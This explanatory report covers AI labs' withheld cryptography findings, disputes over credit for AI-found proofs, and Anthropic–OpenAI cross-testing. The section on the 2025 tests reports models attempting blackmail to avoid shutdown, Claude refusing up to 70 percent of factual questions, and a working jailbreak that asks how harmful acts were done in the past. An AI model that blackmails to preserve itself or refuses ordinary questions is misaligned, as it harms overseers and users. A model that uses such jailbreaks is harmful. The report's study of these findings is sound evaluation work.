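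This division was honest, but the message came across poorly when repeated. The news that the labs had a major breakthrough was short and exciting, while the more useful assurance that it endangered nothing rested on evidence Aaronson could not give without revealing the result. Readers had to trust his reassurance even as he openly declined to rule out something worse.

On Sunday, November 29, Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer who works on cryptography, shared a link to the review group's new website. The group listed 21 eminent cryptographers there, said it aimed to help people deal with advances in codebreaking, and promised a "forthcoming statement" without naming its subject. Many readers took this as a sign that something had broken. Weis later said that the group was independent and that he had not meant his post as an announcement. Also on November 29, Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers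 form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that there was no public evidence of a practical break.

By then, the rumour had moved to RSA, which does not use lattices. Elon Musk replied "I've heard this from a few people" to a post claiming that a leading lab might have cracked RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a very common size. He did not claim to have seen anything himself. In a small field where everyone is talking, several people can repeat the same mistaken story, and a listener will take each retelling as separate confirmation.

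Kobeissi contradicted the RSA story on Monday morning, writing that the result was very significant but did not concern RSA, and that he did not believe it affected Bitcoin or Ethereum as they currently work. When a sceptic mocked him, he posted a hash commitment to the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson credits the hash to Hoskinson, and both men may have posted one. The security researcher Michael Debono then found the title by trying plausible guesses until one matched, with help from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's own model, Fable. A hash protects a text only if nobody can guess it, and a title made of standard technical terms is guessable. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing would have prevented this.

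After the paper's title became public, Aaronson, who had not seen the paper, described the result in stronger terms than Anthropic or the review group later used. He wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", but he also listed reasons why nobody was in immediate danger. Anthropic released the paper later that day, and the group published its assessment.

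### How publication changed the claims

Publication ended the argument over what this result was, because any specialist could read the papers and people no longer had to decide whom to trust. Within a day, the security firm Trail of Bits had published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), in which one of its cryptographers explained that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

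The specialists still differed in emphasis. Aaronson was writing about the mathematical problem, which he no longer considered hard for a quantum computer. The review group was more concerned with the sizes in use, which the new attack cannot break. An engineer choosing a product this year needs the group's assessment, while Aaronson's concern matters to someone designing a standard for 2045. He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. The group recommended keeping the current standards, at the highest security level each application can support, while NIST prepares alternatives based on different mathematics.

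Publishing the lattice papers could not refute rumours about results that Anthropic had not published. In the days after November 30, the NSA's warning revived those rumours, and Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that they were withholding other weaknesses. So people who said the labs were withholding something more serious were right, although the lattice papers did not support their claim and nobody has confirmed the RSA story.

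The rumours' effect on markets is hard to see. Around November 29, Bitcoin stood at $60,752, up 2.3 percent, according to the price ticker on CoinLab's *Aaronson says AI labs likely hold cryptography breakthroughs* (2026). On December 2, Basis Desk's ticker showed $59,296, about 2.4 percent lower, which is an ordinary change for Bitcoin over a few days. A common index of investors' mood was at 11 out of 100 on the earlier date and 12 on the later one. Investors were already very fearful, but it is unclear from these figures whether the rumours were the reason. The sharp falls reported in the press came around the official warnings.

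Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as the rumours began, since the result posed no imminent threat. Knodel wished that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure. Both have a point. The review group needed time to work out what resources the attack would need against real systems, and without that estimate, a paper announcing a fast attack on the problems behind NIST's standards might have caused a panic of its own. But the group's website could have explained in two sentences that the coming result concerned lattices, needed an enormous quantum computer and did not affect current standards. That would have given attackers almost no useful information and removed most of the basis for the RSA story.

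Aaronson defends his conduct by saying that he refused to lie when readers of his blog asked him directly. He could have declined to comment, but he has a 21-year habit of answering every question, so people would have noticed a refusal. Any lab that briefs well-known, outspoken experts will have this problem, but can reduce it by agreeing in advance on a true sentence that everybody may say in public.

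### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises on disclosing a break, communicating with the people it affects and preparing for future breaks. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. Most work at American universities, and the rest include researchers in France, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore. They serve in a personal capacity. None lists a job at Anthropic or OpenAI, though one works at IBM, which also develops AI models.

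Experts were reviewing Anthropic's cryptography before the group existed. In July, the company published an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. Green (2026) discussed both a day later in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. Such commentary is useful, but it comes too late to influence whether or when a lab publishes. A group that sees results beforehand can, in principle, influence both decisions.

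Knodel noted the irony that a group formed to give measured guidance set off speculation by announcing itself. The timing largely caused this. People who hear of a review group only when it has something to review will treat its appearance as an alarm. A group that met monthly and regularly reported on minor results would attract much less attention when it received a major one.

The group has issued one statement, on the lattice papers, and has published no procedures. This makes it hard to judge how well the group can serve as a verifier, an outsider who can confirm a lab's claims to people who are not allowed to see the evidence.

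### What the reviewers could check

The reviewers did not need Anthropic's model to check the mathematics, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. For some results, a computer can check every step of the proof using the programming language Lean. But as Knodel points out, a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications that people attribute to it. Somebody still has to work out what a theorem about ever-larger lattices implies for a phone that uses n = 256. Doing this was probably the group's most valuable contribution. It tried to make the attack as efficient as possible before estimating the resources it would need, and made assumptions favourable to the attacker, so its reassurance does not depend on Anthropic's description.

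The group could not check other claims. It rightly attributed one of them to the company, writing that "Anthropic said" it had found no improved attack on unstructured lattices. Reviewers can check an attack they are shown, but they can't confirm that a lab looked hard and found nothing, or that it didn't leave out a better attack. To assess that, the group would need records of what the models tried and how much computing time they used. Its statement urges labs to share such information, including which systems resisted attack. Reviewers would still have to trust that the records were complete, unless they could run the model themselves.

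The dates of discovery are also hard to establish. The group can testify that Anthropic had the results by November 16, which would be strong evidence in a dispute over priority, but it cannot say how long the company had them before that.

Expert reading is also becoming a bottleneck. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, could not read one of them without AI help, though she had spent years working towards the same theorem. An advisory group can reasonably recommend publishing proofs that its members do not fully understand, because publication lets everyone else check them. Recommending secrecy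 on the same basis is harder to justify, since few other people will have the chance to find a mistake.

The cryptographers also used AI models to help optimise the lattice attack and estimate the computing resources it would need. This is sensible, but it can disclose a result that is still secret. A reviewer who enters OpenAI's unpublished method into an Anthropic model sends it to OpenAI's competitor. The safest option is to run a model on the reviewers' own computers, though it may be weaker than the one that made the discovery.

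### Submission, confidentiality and conflicts of interest

The group's site has no rules on who may submit a finding. It lists an email address for would-be contributors, which could be used for submissions, but does not describe how the group would handle them. In the lattice case, Anthropic approached several of the members itself. That is a reasonable way to start, but a lab that chooses its own reviewers can avoid those most likely to object. A university researcher with a dangerous result, or an employee who thinks a lab is withholding one for too long, would not know whether the group would accept the case.

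The group also has not said whether its members sign confidentiality terms. A lab is unlikely to share a dangerous method with people who are free to publish it, but reviewers who promise complete silence cannot warn anyone if the lab behaves badly. The reviewers are also active researchers in the same field, so one of them may already be working on a similar attack when Anthropic's paper arrives. If she publishes her own version a month later, Anthropic may suspect that she used its ideas, and she will have trouble proving otherwise. If a group reviewed findings from two rival labs, its members might realise that both had found the same flaw but be bound not to tell either lab about the other.

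Conflicts of interest are almost unavoidable, since the people who understand a system best are often those who built it. Two members, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, introduced the structured form of LWE with a colleague in 2010, and Lyubashevsky helped design both standards. Others list affiliations with cryptography companies, and one lists an affiliation with a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrencies. The group discloses these affiliations but has published no policy on when a member must stand aside.

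Little suggests that the conflicts of interest distorted the statement on lattices. A panel trying to protect its members' designs would probably not have predicted that the attack would improve, or asked NIST to standardise alternatives even if they were somewhat less efficient. Excluding the designers would also have removed people who were especially able to find an error. But readers outside the field can't easily judge whether an assessment is fair, and a published rule on such conflicts would give them some protection if a future assessment were distorted.

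The lattice papers were an easy case because Anthropic wanted to publish and the reviewers saw no danger in it. The statement does not show whether the reviewers gave advice about timing, or whether Anthropic followed it. The elliptic-curve finding is a much harder case, and the group has made no statement about it. If reviewers thought a lab should name the vulnerable systems and the lab refused, their only real power would be to tell the public, which a strict confidentiality commitment would forbid. They could keep some of that power if the lab agreed beforehand to let them publish a short warning, without the method, after a set number of days of disagreement. A lab that expected to act reasonably would lose little by accepting this arrangement.

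## Who found it first: the Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT results

Outsiders cannot tell which company found the elliptic-curve weakness first, because the methods and dates are secret. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also reached two famous results in mathematics and computer science at nearly the same time, and much more of the evidence about those results is public. Neither result put anyone in danger, so the people involved had reason to stay silent only while they checked their work and wrote it up. One of the two cases still ended in a bitter public dispute over credit.

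### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that starts moving smoothly reaches infinite speed somewhere in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would show that the equations sometimes fail. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

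The dispute concerns two variations of the problem. First, the fluid may have no viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion), which reduces the equations to the simpler Euler equations. Second, the fluid may move freely or under a smooth outside force. The official problem allows such a force in a proof of blowup, where the equations fail, but most experts left it out because they assumed it made no difference, according to Howlett in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years developing a way to use the force to make the equations fail. A blowup without any outside force is a stronger result.

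### From August 15 to September 8

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this approach about a year before the dispute. They worked without official backing from either employer and used Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and other models, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). In August they proved that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force. The AI-written proof was almost unreadable, so they held it back while they tried to turn it into a normal paper.

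OpenAI gave its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On September 1, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had just begun training an unusually strong model, and ran it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Alpöge and Buckmaster prove blowup for the forced Euler equations | Buckmaster's word |
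| August 22 | They confirm the proof in Lean | Buckmaster's word |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears the rumours and launches its agents | OpenAI's word |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI, who asks for details and offers computing resources | An email that Buckmaster has published |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents prove blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI's word |
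| September 6 | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster | OpenAI's word for the check; both sides confirm that they spoke |
| September 7 | Alpöge and Buckmaster publish | Public papers |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes | Public paper and Lean code |

OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after the pair's, according to Quanta Magazine. The company reported that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents (copies of the model working together) active at once. Over 88 hours, the agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments. OpenAI counted 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried. Its executives said solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

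Nearly 100 of the agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved blowup without any force, a stronger Euler result than the pair's. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. If the 50 hours began at the launch, the move happened on September 3 or early on September 4, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed within about 38 hours.

Buckmaster had emailed OpenAI on September 3. The email did not name the problem, but he specializes in fluid equations, so his name was a clue. OpenAI attributes its change of plan to the Euler proof, which is enough to explain the change, but the dates alone don't rule out that the email also had some influence.

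### The private conversations

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, first approached Alpöge by text message. Bubeck has confirmed that a circulating screenshot of the message is genuine, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. In the message, he wrote that an internal model had solved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input" and that OpenAI cared most about giving the pair credit for being first. He promised them "all the academic accolades".

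When Bubeck made this offer, he believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes. He learned on September 6 that they had solved the forced Euler equations instead. This left no shared result for which OpenAI could concede priority, and the two sides had to work out how much credit a large step towards the answer deserved.

Buckmaster says he heard two proposals that day. In one, the pair would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper on the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. Buckmaster declined both. He says that Bubeck twice asked that Alpöge be removed as an author, and that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career.

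Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge as an author of his own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, when he remarked that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work, and did not know how he could give such a person access to an unreleased model. He also says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models. Bubeck apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he says he retracted immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his staff had acted with integrity.

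The accounts are closer than they first appear. Both men say that Alpöge's job was an obstacle to his authorship, and Buckmaster himself describes the second proposal as being about a paper on OpenAI's proof. If that description is right, Bubeck was not asking Alpöge to give up credit for work he had already done. But the proposal would still have split a team of two, with only one of them an author of the paper that most people would remember.

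Nobody had settled beforehand whether Alpöge was acting as a private mathematician or as an Anthropic employee. The two sides had to negotiate that, along with authorship and timing, in one afternoon when both held finished results. They published in almost the order that Buckmaster had turned down.

### What the evidence can settle

Lean can verify that each proof is correct, but not when someone found it or what they had seen beforehand. The public files show only that the pair had their result by September 7 and OpenAI had its own by September 8. A trusted timestamp could have established the earlier dates without revealing the proofs. The evidence for what was said on the calls is testimony, and The Pioneer found no independent inquiry that had resolved the differences.

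Similar methods are weak evidence of copying here. According to Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but the Navier–Stokes proof does follow a similar method. Buckmaster regarded the use of a force as a warning sign because he knew of almost nobody else trying it. But the official problem includes versions with a force, and OpenAI says it assigned every version to some of its agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one from those two and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Both sides could therefore have taken the idea from the same earlier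 work.

The question about Codex is harder to dismiss. Buckmaster says the pair put all their drafts into it, so they were giving unpublished work to a company that might compete with them. OpenAI first said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely". A day later it said categorically that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

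If the later statement is right, it removes the most serious suspicion, because those two months include the August 15 breakthrough. It does not cover the earlier months of the project. OpenAI has not published the materials behind its investigation or its agents' full logs. TNW suggests that the logs would help settle the matter, as would knowing which Codex plans the pair used and whether those plans allowed training on their data.

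### Why a rumour is so valuable

Altman confirmed that OpenAI tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. The rumours were wrong, but they led OpenAI to a solution within days.

A rumour that is probably false can still justify a search for a solution. Suppose an attempt costs $3 million, a solution is worth $50 million in publicity, and a lab gives its model a 2 percent chance of success. The expected gain is $1 million, which is less than the cost, so the attempt is not worthwhile. The lab then hears that a rival's model has succeeded. It thinks the rumour has only a 25 percent chance of being true, but that if it is true, its own model has a 30 percent chance of success. Its overall chance rises to 9 percent (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.02), and the expected gain rises to $4.5 million, which is more than the cost. These figures are invented,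 and OpenAI also had another reason to try, because it wanted to test a new model.

Speed makes the information even more useful. A mathematician who heard that a colleague had solved a famous problem used to gain little by working on it too, because repeating the work could take years, but OpenAI needed 88 hours. When OpenAI started, Alpöge and Buckmaster had held their Euler proof for 17 days and were checking it and making it readable. Anyone who takes several weeks to write a careful paper now risks losing the next result to a lab that has heard about the work.

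The programmer Simon Willison quotes a warning from Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, that researchers may respond by no longer sharing promising directions. That would slow research for everyone, including the labs, whose models learn from published mathematics. Withholding ideas might also fail to keep them secret. Rumours about Alpöge and Buckmaster spread although the pair had published nothing, and those rumours could do damage even if they were inaccurate.

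### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration on September 11 about the race to solve famous problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories argue that solving a problem is only a means to understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the field. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism.

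The declaration proposes no specific rules, such as how long a lab should wait before competing with work it has heard about, or what it owes the people whose progress prompted its search. Tao explained that the group had no time for wide consultation. Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signatories, told the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 for its article *数学在被毁灭？* (2026) that mathematicians must now draw up rules quickly. The earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, went somewhat further. The Pioneer reports that it called for disclosure, proper attribution and independent review.

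More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' declaration by September 16, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they produce. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to change this. In the other, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less troubled. He accepts that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to whoever first solves a difficult problem, but compares this to the way technology has made other skills obsolete.

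Nguyen may be right about the long run, but careers in mathematics still depend on being first. A norm of careful writing also does little good without some protection for people who wait. Alpöge and Buckmaster were following that norm when OpenAI overtook them.

Alpöge waited less time before his next release. On November 20 he released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he said he had obtained four days earlier, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September the pair had wanted readers to see a normal mathematical argument first, but this time he published 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable proof. He had a good reason, since Claude's attempts at an explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages, and there is no evidence that the September dispute influenced him.

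Quanta Magazine also reported on November 20 that Alpöge and Buckmaster claim to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem for a fluid with no outside force acting on it, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. OpenAI was first to meet the conditions of the Millennium problem, but if the pair's proof is right, they have answered the question most experts originally wanted answered. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

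### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The next near-tie, over 3-SAT, caused much less trouble. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a group of on-off switches can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting of n switches means checking up to 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume this hypothesis or a stronger one.

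Both labs' models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) is the main account of how they did so. Each company's paper gives a 3-SAT running time of 2^(c · n log log n / √(log n)), where c is a constant. Because log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis rules out. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, but that algorithm is also fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

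Both companies date their algorithm to October 16, and both announced it on October 26. The evidence for the earlier date is the companies' own statements. According to Novaknown, Science reported that an OpenAI team spent ten days rewriting an unreadable first version, which fits the dates but does not prove them. The papers show only that both labs had the result by the announcement. A company inventing a date would probably have chosen one that put it ahead, although it might have settled for a tie if it knew its rival's date.

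It is unclear whether the labs coordinated. Novaknown describes no agreement or contact between them. If each had picked a random weekday in the three weeks after October 16, their dates would have matched about one time in 15, so chance is possible but not very likely. They could also have arrived at the same date without any promise. Science covered both results, and a reporter who asks one lab to comment on a rival's work reveals that the rival is about to publish. After September, both companies had good reason to avoid another argument, and a joint date would have been an easy way to avoid one.

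The tie left few grounds for a dispute. Neither lab could show that it was first, and no outside mathematician said that either had overtaken his unpublished work. Anthropic reported that its model found the algorithm without human input, using 14 million tokens, about 1/9,000 of the number OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. If a discovery takes so few tokens, a lab that kept it secret could hardly expect to remain the only one to know it.

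### Reviewers without confidentiality agreements

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its result, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. The three took no payment and signed no non-disclosure agreement. They opened a public discussion of the proofs and warned readers that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers.

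Under this arrangement, the reviewers could criticise the paper openly, ask other researchers for help and discuss Anthropic's proof alongside OpenAI's, which members of a confidential panel may not be free to do. Volunteers did some of the most useful work. Lean had checked the running times on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers described a model closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, reported on November 6 that he had closed this gap for both labs, with help from Claude.

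Open review can also be slow, because the reviewers are unpaid academics with other duties. By late November the three had issued no report and set no date for one, though they were planning an online meeting before the end of the year. The delay did little harm, because the proofs were public and Lean had already checked them. Open review would not work for the elliptic-curve weakness, which is too dangerous to discuss on a blog.

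### Two proofs from the same model

A smaller case from July raises the question of what independent discovery means when researchers use the same AI. It concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop someone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read later. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, found a proof that an efficient version exists without extra assumptions. So did Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, two professors in California. The two papers were submitted three hours apart, according to Hall in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, and both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

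Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at a talk earlier that month. Ragavan then let the model work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it, while Ananth and Sahai used it with a system built at Sahai's university that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Ananth said that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it.

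Neither team needed the other's proof, so as far as honesty is concerned, they worked independently. Both deserve credit for choosing the question, guiding the model and checking its work. But their agreement is weaker evidence that the proof is right than agreement between two people working by hand, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Checking the proof in Lean can remove that worry, whichever model wrote it.

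Their near-tie also suggests that a discovery may not stay secret for long. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that current models can find a certain weakness, and that if they can, any lab that looks for it has an 80 percent chance of finding it. Before searching, the lab should give a rival that looks a 40 percent chance of success. If its own model finds the weakness, it knows that current models can do so, and its estimate of the rival's chance should rise to 80 percent. A lab's own success is therefore evidence that others may soon succeed, even if nobody leaks anything.

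The warning is strongest when the rival uses the same model. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, though separate products, are trained on much of the same literature, and the 3-SAT results suggest that they can make the same finding at about the same time. Ragavan needed only a model that OpenAI had recently released and a question he had heard in a talk, so a lab that withholds a finding also has to consider whether its own customers could use a model to rediscover it.

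## Confidential testing and information sharing between labs

A lab that has made a dangerous discovery wants to know whether a rival's models could make it too. It can guess, or the two companies can agree to test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in the summer of 2025 and nearly signed a contract for further tests in 2026. Such testing requires a company to let its competitor learn something sensitive and to trust it to use that knowledge only for safety.

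### The 2025 tests

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, which lets customers' software send questions to a model (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The tests did not include unreleased models, such as GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August.

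OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a report on the other's models, and both reports were public by August 27. OpenAI linked to Anthropic's report and advised people to read the two together. Publishing jointly made it hard for either company to criticise its rival while suppressing criticism of itself.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly on one test of whether a model would give away a password. When OpenAI tested the Claude models' factual knowledge, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. They were also somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One jailbreak that worked was to ask how people had done something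 harmful in the past.

Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. Every model tested would attempt blackmail to avoid shutdown if the scenario gave it a strong enough reason and a clear opportunity.

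Both companies described weaknesses in their own methods. OpenAI used software to grade the jailbreak answers, then checked many of the apparent failures by hand and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on its main jailbreak test. Without this check, it would have published an unfair criticism of a competitor. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score results, which could introduce bias, and some of its tests used a format that may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

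### The dispute over API access

On August 1, after the tests but before the reports, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch, in "direct violation" of Anthropic's terms of service. Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse engineer the service. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. According to The American Bazaar, its spokesperson called the decision disappointing, given that OpenAI's API remained available to Anthropic.

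Anthropic and OpenAI could both be right, because labs commonly test each other's products, but a contract can still forbid tests whose results guide the development of a competing product. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The comparisons on sensitive subjects resemble the safety tests that Anthropic had agreed to.

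Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would qualify. The companies still published their reports four weeks later, and OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers in its own, but the dispute showed how easily a lab can lose access that it has only as a customer.

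### The draft agreement of 2026

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding plan to run a series of tests for flaws and potential dangers in each other's models, according to an early report from The Information, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A binding contract would have given both companies firmer rights. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 relayed the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to retain the other's data during testing.

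OpenAI and Anthropic's deal to test each other's AI reached the contracting stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons", as a news summary quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) put it. Ehsan suggests two obstacles, distillation and legal liability. Distillation means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger model's answers, and a tester collects the answers needed to do this. Liability arises because if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, anyone harmed can use the warning as evidence that the company knew of the risk. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in that case "would be enormous".

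Liability seems the more likely obstacle. The draft covered only models the companies already sold, so it would have added little to the risk of distillation, and the promise not to retain data would have limited that risk further. A written warning would have created a new liability risk. But this is a guess, because the participants have not explained why the negotiation failed.

By mid-September, OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, its policy chief Chris Lehane said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). It is unclear whether those talks included mutual testing.

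The draft would not have helped much with the cryptographic weaknesses even if the companies had signed it, because unreleased models found the weaknesses and the draft excluded such models. Anthropic could not have used it to learn whether OpenAI's newest system could make the same discovery.

### What a testing contract has to settle

Labs first need to settle which models the tester may use, which safeguards will be off, and how many questions the tester may ask. Too little access can hide dangers. Some of Anthropic's tests in 2025 depended on writing the opening words of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do. Someone who stole the model could do this freely, so a tester who can't may underestimate what a thief could do.

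A clause on permitted use limits what the tester may do with the results. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists permitted uses of shared information that could serve as a starting point. They include planning for incidents, improving defences against known attacks and designing safety evaluations. A testing contract could also forbid certain uses, such as training a model on the answers or comparing products for a sales pitch. It would be harder to forbid a lab to use what it learned when choosing research projects, because a tester who sees a rival's model solve a problem in cryptography can't forget that the problem is solvable.

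Staff separation reduces this risk by keeping the knowledge among people who don't build competing products. The contract could name the testers, give them their own API account and bar them from related product work for some months afterwards. A separate account would also have made the 2025 dispute easier to resolve, because both companies could have seen which queries belonged to the safety tests. However, the people best able to find a model's flaws are often the ones who train models, and a lab may not want to spare them.

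Rules on keeping test records are harder to write than the short promise in the 2026 draft suggests. A tester who deletes every answer cannot use the answers to copy the model, but also cannot prove later that the model behaved dangerously. The company that owns the model can see the test questions as they arrive, and if it keeps them, it can train its next model to pass. A workable clause would therefore bind both sides. An outside custodian could keep the full record for a fixed period, while the two companies kept only a summary and the examples needed to fix a flaw.

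The owner of a model needs time before publication to correct mistakes in a report, like the grading errors that OpenAI found. If the owner can also veto reports, outsiders will see only the favourable ones and will not know whether an unpublished test found problems. The contract should instead give the owner, say, 30 days to comment and the right to publish a reply alongside the report. It should also say who gets credit if a test produces a discovery. Suppose an OpenAI researcher asks Claude a clever question about elliptic curves and Claude finds a new attack. OpenAI supplied the question and Anthropic supplied the model, so each has a reasonable claim to credit, and each now knows a secret that the other may want to publish.

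The hardest clause to write covers what a company must do when a rival's test reveals a serious danger, because the warning may be wrong. In a hypothetical example, 5 percent of models have a serious hidden flaw, and the tester detects 80 percent of these flaws but raises a false alarm about 10 percent of the sound models. Out of 1,000 models, it would issue 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of its warnings would be right. A company would soon regret signing an agreement that made it delay a release after every warning, but it would gain little from the tests if it could ignore every warning.

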